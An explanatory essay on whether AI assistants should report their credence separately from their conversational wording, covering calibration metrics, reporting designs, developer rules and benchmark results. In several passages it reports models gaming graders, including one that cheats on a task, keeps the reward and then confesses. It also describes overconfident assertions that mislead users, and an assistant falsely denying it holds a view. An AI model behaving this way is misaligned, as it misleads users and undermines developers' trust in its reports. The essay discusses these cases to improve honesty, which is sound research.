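# Should an AI keep separate registers for its own credence and for conversation?

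## What separate registers for belief and conversation would look like

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to produce more text. Developers train these models further to give correct answers that are also readable, tactful and useful. Because the same few sentences have to serve all of these aims, the wording of an answer is a poor guide to how probable the answer is. One proposal is to leave the assistant's usual way of speaking unchanged and have the model, or a device attached to it, produce a second output that gives only that probability.

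Suppose a user asks when a minor bridge opened. The assistant answers "It opened in 1907", and a separate report gives that date a probability of 0.60. The answer leaves out the considerable doubt shown in the report, but that isn't necessarily an error. All the other years together share the remaining 0.40, so 1907 is the best single answer, and a user who needs a date for a photo caption gets a short reply. The assistant words its answer with tone, brevity and helpfulness in mind, but sets the probability only for accuracy. A probability of 0.60 is good if, among many claims given that probability, about 60 in 100 turn out true.

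This kind of gap can also be a fault. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) explains that the company judges a model's main answer on several criteria, including correctness, style, helpfulness, compliance and safety. It acknowledges that these signals can together push a model toward unwanted behaviour, and that some datasets reward a confident guess more than an honest admission of uncertainty. A reader who sees only the sentence about the bridge cannot tell whether the model left out its uncertainty just to be brief or because training taught it to sound confident.

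### Terms

The report contains a credence, which is a degree of belief in a claim, given as a probability from 0 to 1. Philosophers use the word for people, and using it for a model leaves open whether the model believes things as people do. A credence always belongs to a definite claim. "Opened" might mean the ribbon-cutting or the first traffic, so a credence of 0.60 has to specify which. A bare "confidence: 60%" on a screen is even more ambiguous. Augenstein (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, found that people interpret a chatbot's confidence in diverse and ambiguous ways.

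A register is a way of speaking with its own purpose and rules, marked so that a reader can tell which one is in use. The assistant's ordinary prose is its conversational register. A credence report, which only states how probable the model takes a claim to be, would be a separate register. The marking can range from a pair of tags to a separate screen. Without such marking, a "0.60" in the middle of a chatty paragraph is part of the conversation and open to the same pressures as the words around it.

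A hedge is a phrase, such as "probably" or "I'm not sure, but", that weakens a claim. It belongs to the conversational register, where it may express doubt or just politeness.

Verbalized confidence is the confidence level a model states in words or digits when asked. It is easy to obtain because it only takes a question such as "how sure are you, from 0 to 1?" *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) objects that the number is sensitive to the phrasing of the request and conflates whether the model internally registers its uncertainty with whether it puts that uncertainty accurately into words.

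Token-probability confidence can be measured without asking the model how sure it is. A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and its confidence in an answer can be computed from the probabilities of the words it used. But those probabilities also reflect phrasing. Suppose the model gives "It opened in" a probability of 0.5, because it might as easily have begun "The bridge opened in", and then gives "1907" a probability of 0.6. The date scores 0.6 and the whole sentence scores 0.3, only because the model could have worded the opening differently. *Not One Belief* (2026) draws the general lesson for conversations that likelihood measures fluency, and that a good score on one confidence signal is no substitute for a score on another.

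A third source of numbers is sampling. If a developer asks the model the bridge question twenty times and twelve answers give 1907, the agreement rate is 0.60. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) scores sampling, token probabilities, stated numbers and hedges side by side, so the literature already treats them as separate measures, even when it calls them all "confidence".

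### Three measures

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the claims turn out true. Of claims given 70 percent, 70 percent should be true. Nobody can check this on a single claim, because a probability of 0.60 that the bridge opened in 1907 is compatible with either outcome. Researchers therefore score a confidence signal over many answers, and three measures recur in almost every study. The formulas below follow *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026).

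For example, a model might answer ten questions and get six right. Report A gives 0.9 to five of the answers and 0.6 to the other five. Three answers in each group are right.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ over bins b of (n(b) / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

n(b) is the number of answers in the bin, N the total, acc(b) the share that are right and conf(b) the mean confidence. In report A, the 0.9 bin has an accuracy of 0.6, so its gap is 0.3, while the 0.6 bin has no gap. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.15, where zero means perfect calibration.

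The Brier score drops the bins and takes the squared gap between probability and outcome, averaged over all answers:

Brier = (1 / N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

The outcome yᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The bridge report scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 if 1907 is right and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 if it is wrong. Report A averages 0.285 over its ten answers, which is worse than the 0.25 that reporting 0.5 on every question would score.

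The Brier score is useful for training as well as for grading because a model minimizes its expected penalty by reporting a claim's true chance. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. If the true chance is q and the model reports p, the expected penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on the report, and it is zero when p equals q.

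AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, ignores the numbers themselves and looks at their order. It is the chance that a random right answer got higher confidence than a random wrong one:

AUROC = P(conf of right answer > conf of wrong answer) + ½ P(tie)

A value of 1 means every right answer ranks above every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Report A has six right answers and four wrong ones, which makes 24 pairs. The right answer ranks higher in 6 pairs, lower in 6 and ties in 12. Each tie counts as half, so the value is (6 + 6) / 24 = 0.5.

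Two other ways of reporting on the same ten answers show how far the measures can come apart (ECE here uses ten equal bins).

| Report | Confidence given | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 on five answers, 0.6 on five, three right in each group | 0.15 | 0.285 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.6 on all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.98 on the six right answers, 0.92 on the four wrong | 0.36 | 0.34 | 1.0 |

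Report B has a perfect ECE but cannot help anyone decide which dates to look up. *CALIBER* (2026) publishes AUROC alongside the other two measures because a signal can be well calibrated on average and still fail to tell successes from failures. Report C is very overconfident but ranks every answer correctly, so a developer could repair it by mapping 0.98 to something high and 0.92 to something low. AUROC depends only on order, so such rescaling doesn't change it. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* criticizes AUROC for this and rates it less useful for deployment. That criticism is fair when a person will read the number, but the ranking matters more for software that only has to pick out the least reliable answers for a second look.

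All three measures need a number. Someone has to assign one to a hedge like "probably" before it can be scored, so any score for hedged prose partly reflects that choice.

### Designs, from least to most separate

A report can influence the conversational voice in two ways. If the report's text is in the conversation, the model processes it as input when writing what comes next. If developers train the model to report better, they change its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), which are also used to produce its answers. The designs below are ordered from least to most separate in form, but a more separate form does not always block more of this influence.

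The minimal design has one register and expresses doubt in the wording of the answer, as in "I think it opened in 1907." *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) calls this linguistic confidence and favours it because it takes little computation and is close to how people talk. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's statement of how its models should behave, made it the default, with percentages only when a user or developer asks for them. The document was updated again in August 2026 (*Model Release Notes*, 2026). The guideline suggests "I think" or "I believe" for a leading guess with a decent likelihood of being wrong, so the bridge answer should probably have included one of them. It also ties hedging to whether the doubt would change what the user does and how serious a mistake would be, so two claims with the same credence can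 rightly get different wording. Both the user and the developer see the hedge, and the question of influence hardly arises, because the report of credence and the conversational answer are the same text.

The next step is to attach a number or label to the answer, as in "It opened in 1907. Confidence: 0.60." The idea goes back at least to OpenAI's *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (2022), in which a GPT-3 model learned to add phrases like "90% confidence" or "high confidence". Current versions usually put the level between tags, and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) works with a probability, a digit from 0 to 9, and the words low, medium and high. The developer always sees the tagged text and can show it to the user or remove it. A number written after the answer cannot change that answer, but it can affect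 the next turn if it stays in the conversation history.

The evidence conflicts on whether training a model to state its confidence makes its answers less accurate. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compared two methods that train answers and stated confidence in the same weights with a new method, CoCal, that keeps them separate. On five mathematical datasets, the shared-weight methods ended 9.9 and 5.0 percentage points lower in accuracy. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss on factual questions, where accuracy rose from 34.5 to 35.8 percent. The reward in that study was 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one, where p is the stated confidence. This equals one point for being right minus the Brier penalty. The tasks and training recipes differ too much for either result to settle the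 question, but it is clearly possible for confidence training to interfere with accuracy.

A model can flag its uncertainty with a special marker instead of rating it on a scale. Guo and colleagues also trained a model to write a fixed marker in the middle of its reasoning whenever the current step looked unreliable. The reward was 5.0 for a right answer without the marker, 3.5 for a right answer with it, 0 for a wrong answer with it and −2.0 for a wrong answer without it. The marker is meant for the developer's software, which can respond by looking up the doubtful fact. A user who sees only the finished answer doesn't see the marker, but the lookup happens before the answer is written and is meant to change what the model tells the user. In that respect the marker is less separate from the conversation than a plain number at the end.

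*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) instead places its marker after the solution, using one token for "more likely correct than not" and another for the opposite. The bridge at 0.60 and a near-certainty at 0.99 would get the same token, although a developer who can see the token's probability might recover a more precise estimate.

In a second-pass design, the assistant finishes its answer and then gets a second prompt to estimate how likely that answer is to be right. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gives the model the question, the four answer options and its earlier choice, then has it pick one of ten confidence classes, from "No chance" (0.0–0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9–1.0), without reasoning or explanation. A related technique, P(True), has the model judge whether its answer is correct and uses the probability of the word "True" as the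 confidence. The estimate goes to whoever sends the second prompt, normally the developer, who may pass it on. The second prompt can't change the finished answer, and the method needs no training that might change later answers. The answer can still influence the estimate, however, because the model sees the assistant's confident wording when it makes the estimate.

Rewarding the credence report separately from the answer addresses a different pressure. If human or automated graders prefer confident answers and score the report together with the answer, training will tend to raise the reported number to match the prose. OpenAI's confession method, which trains a model to report its own rule-breaking and shortcuts, separates the two rewards. A system message requests the confession after the answer, and a separate reward model scores it only for honesty. That score never affects the reward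 for the answer. Confessions mainly cover whether an answer followed its instructions, so a credence report would adapt the method by replacing the honesty grade with a calibration score such as Brier. The report goes to whoever requests it, which in practice is the developer.

Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) point out in *Split Personality Training* that confession training still changes the weights that produce the answers. They put the honest reporter into an adapter, a small set of added weights that stays switched off while the main model answers. Developers switch it on afterwards, never show its output to users, and cut that output from the history before the next turn. The reporter therefore can't affect the main model's answers through shared weights or through the conversation history.

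The most separate design estimates the model's confidence without having the model put it into words. A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a property, such as truth, from a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. Sarfati and colleagues use probes to estimate whether a forecast is correct, without modifying the model. In CoCal, a small companion network takes in the model's internal states from the finished answer and outputs a number between 0 and 1. This takes about a fifth of a millisecond, while generating the answer takes roughly a third of a second. EliCal, an earlier system that Ni, Bi and colleagues described in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025), takes its reading at the last word of the question, before any answer exists. It therefore estimates the chance that the model will get the question right, whereas CoCal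 estimates the chance that this particular answer is right. For the bridge, the two estimates could easily differ, for instance if the model usually answers 1907 but wrote 1911 this time.

Only someone with access to the model's internals can take such a reading, which in practice means the developer or anyone running a model whose weights are public. Users see it if the developer chooses to display it. The reading doesn't change what the model says in conversation unless somebody acts on it. The CoCal paper acknowledges as a limitation that the companion does not directly improve the model's own verbalized confidence. A user who sees only the chat would still read "It opened in 1907".

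## The arguments for and against keeping the two apart

The developer could warn that user by displaying the 0.60 somewhere else or by training the assistant to word the sentence less flatly. Rewording is simpler, so anyone who proposes a second register has to explain why rewording isn't enough.

### Why wording is a poor measure of credence

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that when developers reward an answer for many qualities at once, a model can learn to write answers that merely look good to the automated grader. They expect confessions to be less prone to this, and their reasoning also applies to credence. For instance, graders who like a modest tone will encourage hedges unrelated to doubt.

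Product decisions also change a model's wording. In March 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant, one of the models behind ChatGPT, partly to reduce needless caveats and overly declarative phrasing that interrupted the flow of conversation. The update may well have improved the product, but a researcher who counted hedges as a sign of doubt could have recorded a change in doubt that month even on questions where the model was as reliable as before.

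An assistant that hedges by a sensible rule still hides its credence. OpenAI (2025) ranks the possible outcomes in its Model Spec of that October: a confident right answer is best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and, worst of all, a confident wrong answer. Suppose a developer turns this ranking into points. Let a be the extra points that plain wording earns when the answer is right, and b the extra points it loses when the answer is wrong. If the answer has probability q of being right, plain wording beats a hedge on average when

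q × a > (1 − q) × b, that is, when q > b / (a + b)

For a photo caption, a and b might both be 1. The threshold is then 0.5, so the AI states the bridge date, which has a credence of 0.60, without a hedge. In a legal dispute over the bridge's age, b might be 4, which raises the threshold to 0.8, so the AI hedges the same date. These points are invented, since the Spec gives only their order. Each wording suits its user, but someone who reads "I think it opened in 1907" can infer only that the credence fell below some unknown threshold.

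If an AI reports its credence separately from conversation, the number doesn't have to reflect the stakes or the tone, so developers can score it directly against what turns out to be true. This works only for claims that somebody can eventually check, and it requires a rule for choosing which claims get a number. A 300-word answer may contain thirty claims, and a report that gave 0.99 to the obvious ones and omitted the doubtful ones could be well calibrated but useless.

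Separation also makes answers easier to read, since few people would finish a text that qualified all thirty of its claims. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks why one company wants to acquire another. OpenAI rejects an explanation stated as fact, but it also rejects a reply that the matter is hard to judge and all speculation. The assistant could instead give the likely reasons briefly and put the individual probabilities in a separate report for anyone who wants them.

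### The "polite liar"

A model can be well calibrated and still mislead its users. In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) gives the example of a model that is 60 percent confident about the origin of the steam engine but says without qualification that Thomas Newcomen invented the first practical one in 1712.

DeVilling then imagines fifty trivia questions on which a model has 70 percent confidence and gets exactly 35 right, so its calibration is perfect. If every answer reads "The answer is X", a user who trusts them all will be wrong fifteen times without warning. ECE and the Brier score can't detect this fault because they score the model's confidence levels, not the wording of its answers. DeVilling compares the model to a doctor who is 60 percent sure of a diagnosis but tells the patient it is definite, which the doctor's good record across many patients doesn't excuse.

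The argument rests on a view of assertion. The philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished the words a person says from the act they perform by saying them. On DeVilling's reading, asserting something means presenting oneself as in a position to know it. The philosopher Paul Grice held that cooperative speakers say only what they believe and have adequate evidence for. DeVilling denies that language models have beliefs but holds them to the same norm, because users treat a model's plain sentences as informative and rely on them.

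This supports a second register only in part. In the trivia case the user never sees the 70 percent. Showing it to the user would help them, but sending it only to developers would not. DeVilling instead proposes making the first register more candid. The assistant would assert plainly above 90 percent confidence, add a qualifier between 60 and 80 percent, and put the uncertainty first below 60 percent. The scheme has no wording for 80 to 90 percent. Trainers would collect human judgements that favour admitted doubt and penalize overconfident assertion, even when the assertion is right.

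To apply that penalty, a grader needs some estimate of how sure the model was or how good its evidence was. If the model says "It opened in 1907" and the date is correct, the grader can't otherwise tell whether the answer was well founded or lucky. DeVilling proposes dividing the assertive force of the wording by the strength of the evidence behind it, but concedes that measuring the evidence remains an open problem. A ratio of 1 means the two are in proportion, and a much larger one means overreach. So a developer who wants the candid voice still needs a credence estimate, or something close to it, during training, even if users never see it.

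One of the paper's comparisons supports stating a number. It compares a weather forecaster whose 60 percent forecasts come true 60 percent of the time with one who says "It might rain" when confidence is low, and concludes that only the second respects the public's need to know about the uncertainty. But a forecaster who announces 60 percent tells the public more. The trivia model, by contrast, misleads because it doesn't disclose its 70 percent figure.

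The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, and some of its claims are too strong. It says that training on human preferences gives truth no weight, whereas Barak and colleagues list correctness among the qualities of a good answer. The point about assertion doesn't depend on that exaggeration.

### Objections to a second register

The main worry is that reporting a credence separately would make candour in conversation seem unnecessary. A developer could display the assistant's credence of 0.60 in a side panel, let it write "It definitely opened in 1907" to please users who like a firm answer, and point to the panel when someone complains. Training could also cause this without anyone planning it. If graders who score the prose can see the reported credence, they may forgive an overconfident sentence because the doubt is recorded there, and training will then produce more such sentences.

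The confession method shows how honesty in one output can coexist with a fault in another. Barak and colleagues describe a model that cheats on a task, keeps the reward it got by cheating, and earns another for admitting it. They acknowledge that confessions report misbehaviour but don't prevent it. In the same way, training could produce an honest reported credence of 0.60 and still leave "definitely" in the prose. A developer can guard against this by having graders who never see the number judge the prose as if there were no report. That rule is sound, but it gives up part of the benefit of separate registers, because the assistant still has to hedge wherever the doubt matters to the user, and the prose gets only a little shorter.

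A further objection is that people take plain assertions as sincere, though conventions can change what an assertion commits a speaker to. A quiz contestant who says "1907" isn't vouching for the date, and OpenAI lets the assistant invent statistics for a satirical article because the user has no reasonable expectation of truth. A chat in which every plain sentence meant "my best guess, see the report" could work similarly, but only for people who know the convention. Someone who asks a chatbot when a bridge opened expects a true answer, and a colleague who receives the date in a forwarded email won't see the panel.

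Reporting a credence beside an answer might also leave the user with two conflicting answers and no way to choose, if the wording implies a different probability. "It definitely opened in 1907" conflicts with a reported credence of 0.60, because "definitely" is also a claim about probability. Without "definitely", there is no conflict, because the sentence gives a date and the number gives the probability that it is correct. The developer could announce that the number always takes precedence, but users would have to remember that. It would be simpler for the AI to say "definitely" only when its credence supports it. User studies would be needed to find out how people react to such pairs in practice.

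### One calibrated voice

All of these objections favour a rival proposal, a single register with calibrated wording. The assistant would write "It probably opened in 1907, but local sources disagree" and give no separate number. Because the warning is in the sentence the user relies on, it is more likely to be copied along with the claim. There is no second channel to explain and no number that could conflict with the wording. Unlike a bare 0.60, words can also give the reason for the doubt, so the user knows what to check. OpenAI's suggestions include "If my sources are correct" and "If my information is up to date".

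DeVilling's example of the Bronze Age collapse shows another advantage of words. A model might put 40 percent on invasion by the Sea Peoples, 30 percent on climate change, 20 percent on a wider systems collapse and 10 percent on other theories. DeVilling would prefer it to say that historians still debate the cause and that several factors probably combined. Making the percentages add up to 100 assumes that exactly one explanation is true, which historians don't believe. A more careful model could give each factor its own probability, but DeVilling's wording is already clearer.

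An AI with a single register can still write "about 60 percent likely" when the user wants precision, which answers a defender of separate registers who might object that hedges are too coarse. It also doesn't need to hedge every claim. OpenAI tells the assistant to leave out uncertain details that aren't essential, and lets it put one qualifier at the end when the doubt affects much of the answer. This addresses most of the complaint about readability.

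The problem of mixed rewards is harder to answer. An assistant with a calibrated voice would still have to please its readers, and whatever pressure made it overconfident before would also affect its hedges and any percentages in its prose. DeVilling proposes training better graders, but they couldn't tell how sure the model was from the prose they were grading. At least during training, they would need an independent estimate from sampling, a probe or a separately scored report. A good voice also adjusts its hedges to the stakes, so a developer who later wants to check whether the model has become overconfident can't recover its credences from those hedges, even if each one was right for its reader.

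If these arguments are right, a candid voice is better for most users, and a separate report is most useful to a developer or researcher who needs to measure something. A company can have both, with hedges in the chat and a calibrated report in the logs, but it would then have to give up on using the report to remove hedges from the chat.

### What the developers' own rules require

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules that require the assistant to be honest in ordinary conversation. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, includes honesty in its aim that Claude be broadly ethical. Claude should sincerely assert only what it believes to be true, even when a falsehood would be more tactful. The word "sincerely" suggests that this standard covers what Claude asserts as its own view, and not, for example, a villain's lines in a story.

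A question about a bridge calls for a sincere answer. If Claude answers "1907" without qualification and its credence is 0.60, whether the answer is sincere depends on how high a credence must be to count as belief, which philosophers dispute. Sincerity doesn't require Claude to report its credence, and reporting it wouldn't make up for saying something Claude didn't believe.

OpenAI's more detailed October 2025 Spec prohibited white lies and required the assistant to be forthright about its knowledge and confidence. When a user asked for an opinion, the assistant was supposed to present it as subjective rather than uncertain, so the Spec already treated opinions and credences differently. By default, the assistant hedged in conversational language, which didn't require a second register, but a developer could create a simple one by requesting percentages.

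The Spec also ranked its rules by how easily other instructions could override them, which gives a separate argument for a second register. The rule on expressing uncertainty was a guideline, the lowest rank, which context alone could override. A developer who asked for a brisk, confident sales assistant might therefore have removed the hedges without mentioning them. The rule against lying was harder to override, but an explicit instruction could still do it. A credence report would be unaffected in both cases if neither developers nor users could switch it off.

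OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to its Model Spec in August 2026. It introduced the current version on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which reorganizes the guidance around five values, including honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, and adds that OpenAI retired much of its detailed style guidance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new and old texts philosophically and practically similar. An AI could satisfy the honesty value either by speaking candidly in conversation or by also giving a separate report of its credence.

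### Contested moral and political questions

Developers sometimes want an assistant to withhold a view. In the October 2025 Spec, OpenAI told its assistant to answer most moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, by describing laws, norms and perspectives without taking a stance. Fundamental human rights were an exception, so the assistant was to state clearly that slavery is wrong. If a user asked whether it believed in affirmative action, it could reply "I don't have any opinions on that" and offer to present the arguments. OpenAI reasoned that an assistant should assist humanity and not shape it, and acknowledged that this principle might be controversial.

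A credence report would undo that restraint. If the assistant says in chat "I don't have any opinions on that" and the panel gives "affirmative action is just" a probability of 0.70, the user has apparently learned the assistant's opinion and found that its denial was false. Declining to share a view would be safer than denying having one. Similarly, Anthropic's constitution allows Claude to withhold information about itself but not to lie about it.

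It isn't clear, though, what the 0.70 would measure. No event will settle whether affirmative action is just, the way an opening date settles a forecast about a bridge or a result settles one about an election. The number therefore can't be given a Brier score, and it might only track opinions in the training data or among the people who graded the answers. Users could still take it for a finding, because it would look exactly like the number for the bridge. Questions about the assistant's own consciousness raise the same problem. OpenAI instructed the assistant to make no confident claim either way, and called its model answer a practical choice of default. A reported credence that repeated the default would add nothing, and nobody could check one that departed from it.

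A developer could exclude contested questions from the report. Somebody would then have to decide which questions count as contested, and people disagree about that too, especially across countries. Giving numbers for some disputed claims and leaving others blank would look like a political position. Exclusion would also withhold the report on the topics where many users would most like to know whether a model leans one way.

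Reporting only on factual claims is easier to defend. On whether to raise taxes on the wealthy, the report could include "a higher top rate would reduce investment" and leave out "taxes should rise". But many factual claims are politically charged, and a reader who sees 0.30 beside "the death penalty deters murder" may take it as a position on the death penalty. The choice of claims can also favor one side. Even if every number were calibrated, giving ten on the economic costs of a tax and none on the services it funds would be selective emphasis, which OpenAI names as a form of steering the user.

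Sending the report only to developers would keep the chat neutral and might still help a company audit its model for political bias, but users would know less than the firms serving them. The Spec defines a developer as any customer who builds on OpenAI's models, so a great many firms could see a leaning that their users couldn't. OpenAI also lets a developer instruct the assistant to argue as an opponent of affirmative action, and concedes that the user may not know this has happened. In that case the report would go to the developer, who already knows the assistant is playing a role, and not to the user, who could use a warning.

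The restriction to factual claims probably has the smallest downside of these rules. Value judgements have no outcome to score, so leaving them out loses no evidence about calibration. Outsiders can also see and criticize a slanted choice of facts. But a company that wants to detect hidden moral leanings in its model would need another method.

### Four testable claims

Much of the argument depends on facts about models and people. Four claims matter most.

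1. The report is more accurate than the voice. To test this, researchers can score both on the same answers, after using a separate set of questions to find the probability that best fits each hedge. If "I think" and "probably" then predict errors as well as the numbers do, developers can measure credence from the prose and don't need a second register for that purpose.

2. Separate training makes the report more honest. Honesty differs from accuracy, since a model may honestly report 0.90 for a date that turns out to be wrong. A fair experiment would train two copies of a model on the same questions, scoring the report together with the answer in one copy and separately in the other. Success with confessions might not carry over. Barak and colleagues found that models confess less reliably when a failure came from genuine confusion than when it was intentional, and a wrong belief about a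 date is closer to confusion.

3. Users read the report correctly. Compared with people who see only candid prose, they should check or reject more of the wrong answers without rejecting more of the right ones. It isn't enough for them to tell researchers that they like the number or trust it.

4. Developers can detect disagreement between the registers. "Definitely" beside 0.60 is the easy case. A plain "1907" beside 0.60 may be fine for a caption and misleading in a legal dispute, so a detector has to take the stakes into account. Agreement isn't proof of accuracy either, because training could make the prose and the number overconfident together, and they would then match.

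## Calibration studies of stated probabilities

The source of the number in a credence report partly determines whether the report is more accurate than the assistant's wording. Developers commonly use four methods to get this number from a language model. The methods can give different numbers for the same answer, so it is unclear whether they measure the same thing. Each has a known drawback and a typical way of failing.

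### Four ways to get a number

The simplest method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did this with multiple-choice questions, using a scale on which 100 means certain and 25 means a blind guess among four options. This method takes only a few extra tokens and works with any model, including commercial ones whose internals outsiders can't see. The most common failure is that the numbers cluster near the top of the scale. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) tested Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, on 1,000 trivia questions. The model gave near-maximum confidence on 97.7 percent of them and got 57.2 percent right.

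A developer can instead multiply or average the token probabilities the model assigned while writing "1907". This needs no extra run, but many commercial services withhold the probabilities. The score also depends on phrasing as well as doubt, and it can hide doubt in reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. If a model considers both 1907 and 1911 and settles on 1907, its final answer copies a date it has already chosen, so the probability is close to 1 however unsure it was. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) give this explanation in *Beyond Binary Rewards* for an ECE of 0.36 on factual questions. The token probabilities still ranked those answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.72, but on mathematics the AUROC was 0.52, barely better than chance.

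P(True), which Damani and colleagues trace to Kadavath and colleagues in 2022, measures confidence as the probability a model gives the word "True" when it judges its own finished answer. The model doesn't write a number, so it can't default to a common one such as 95. The method requires a second run and access to the token probabilities. Its weakness is that the same model writes and judges the answer. If the model learned the wrong opening date in training, it will probably judge that date to be true.

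Sampling measures confidence by how often a model's repeated answers agree. Ni and colleagues took twenty samples per question from three open models and found that agreement tracked correctness better than token probabilities or stated confidence did. Twenty samples take about twenty times as much computation as one answer, and the method also needs a way to recognize that "1907" and "the spring of 1907" are the same answer. Sampling fails on mistakes that the model makes every time. If a popular website has the wrong year, all twenty samples may repeat it. EliCal avoids repeated runs by first training a model to predict the agreement rate in a single pass, then correcting that prediction with questions whose answers are known. With a thousand such questions, it reached about 98 percent of the performance it reached with more than 560,000.

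Cacioli compared three of these signals on the same trivia questions. Asking the model for its confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, a measure based on the probabilities of the first token had 0.701, and taking ten samples had 0.999. The last figure overstates how well sampling works, because Cacioli counted how many of the ten samples were correct, which requires already knowing the answer, rather than how many agreed with each other.

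### What early studies found

Research from 2022 to 2024 found a pattern that newer work mostly repeats. As Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) summarize it in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, models have meaningful information about what they know, but the confidence they express tends to be well above their accuracy. Later training seems partly responsible. Damani and colleagues cite studies in which well-calibrated models became overconfident after reinforcement learning, in which developers reward good answers. However, Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that chat models' stated confidence could be better calibrated than their token probabilities, so asking a model for its confidence can be useful even to people with access to its internals.

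### Current models

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions written by specialists, and models must state their confidence in their answers. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* describes the measure as a root-mean-square calibration error, which squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them, so large gaps count for more than in ECE. The first models tested had errors above 80 percent and accuracy below 10 percent. By February 2026 the errors were smaller but still large. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces Scale AI's figures for that month, which show an error of 50 percent and accuracy of 46 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 49 and 32 percent for GPT-5 Pro, and 46 and 34 percent for Claude Opus 4.6.

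Two of those models look far better on ConfidenceBench. It has 200 private questions, fifty each on spatial reasoning, exact calculation, the wording of well-known books, and facts a model cannot know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Someone who guessed at random and always stated 25 percent would have a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, the best of fifteen models, while five did worse than the random guesser. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's newest models, did worst, at 0.367. Opus 4.6 was slightly underconfident on all four kinds of question.

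Calibration therefore depends on the questions as well as the model. Part of the difference between results on Humanity's Last Exam and ConfidenceBench comes from how the questions were chosen. Humanity's Last Exam accepted only questions that had stumped several leading models, and even a well-calibrated model will look overconfident on questions picked because models like it got them wrong. The ConfidenceBench questions were written by hand without such a filter. Faulty answer keys also add to the measured error. According to an encyclopedia article, an investigation by the research organization FutureHouse suggested that around 30 percent of the answers to the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect.

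ConfidenceBench also has a human comparison, but with only one volunteer. With internet access and one minute per question, the volunteer had a Brier score of 0.105, almost level with the best models. But accuracy also improves a Brier score, and the volunteer got only 70.5 percent right, against 82.7 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. If each had stated their overall accuracy as their confidence on every question, the volunteer would have scored 0.208 and Gemini 0.143. The volunteer's actual confidence figures therefore improved the score by about 0.10 and Gemini's by about 0.04, so the volunteer was much better at telling good answers from guesses.

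Newer models can still cluster their stated confidence near 100 percent. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) audited models from six laboratories as they answered questions as agents, under two conditions labelled clean and buried. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put almost every answer in the band from 90 to 100. Its average stated confidence in that band was about 98 percent in both conditions, and about 82 percent of the answers were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 spread its figures more widely. It was close to calibrated in the clean condition and mildly overconfident in the buried one. Differences within GPT-5.6 Sol's top band might still rank its answers by reliability, but a user would have to know that 97 marks a less reliable answer.

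Khaitan and colleagues tested the more powerful Sol Ultra version on unsolved mathematics. In August 2026 it listed 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, the study of shapes using differential equations, that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling, and gave each a probability. The researchers dropped 13 that had already been solved or were badly formulated. For the other 87 the probabilities averaged 0.617, which implies about 54 solutions. The model settled nine, with computer-checked proofs. Solving nine open problems is remarkable, but the model had predicted about six times as many. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have received for stating 0.5 every time.

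The probabilities were more useful for ranking problems than for estimating the chance of success. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 0.75 or higher and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician with limited computing time would do well to start with the highest-rated problems, though with only nine successes the AUROC of 0.714 is imprecise. The design also exaggerates the overconfidence, because a list of problems the model rated above 0.5 will include many that it overrated and leave out any that it underrated enough to fall below that cutoff. The probabilities are also forecasts of the model's own success, not its credence in the conjectures. A model can be nearly sure that a conjecture is true and still doubt that it can prove it.

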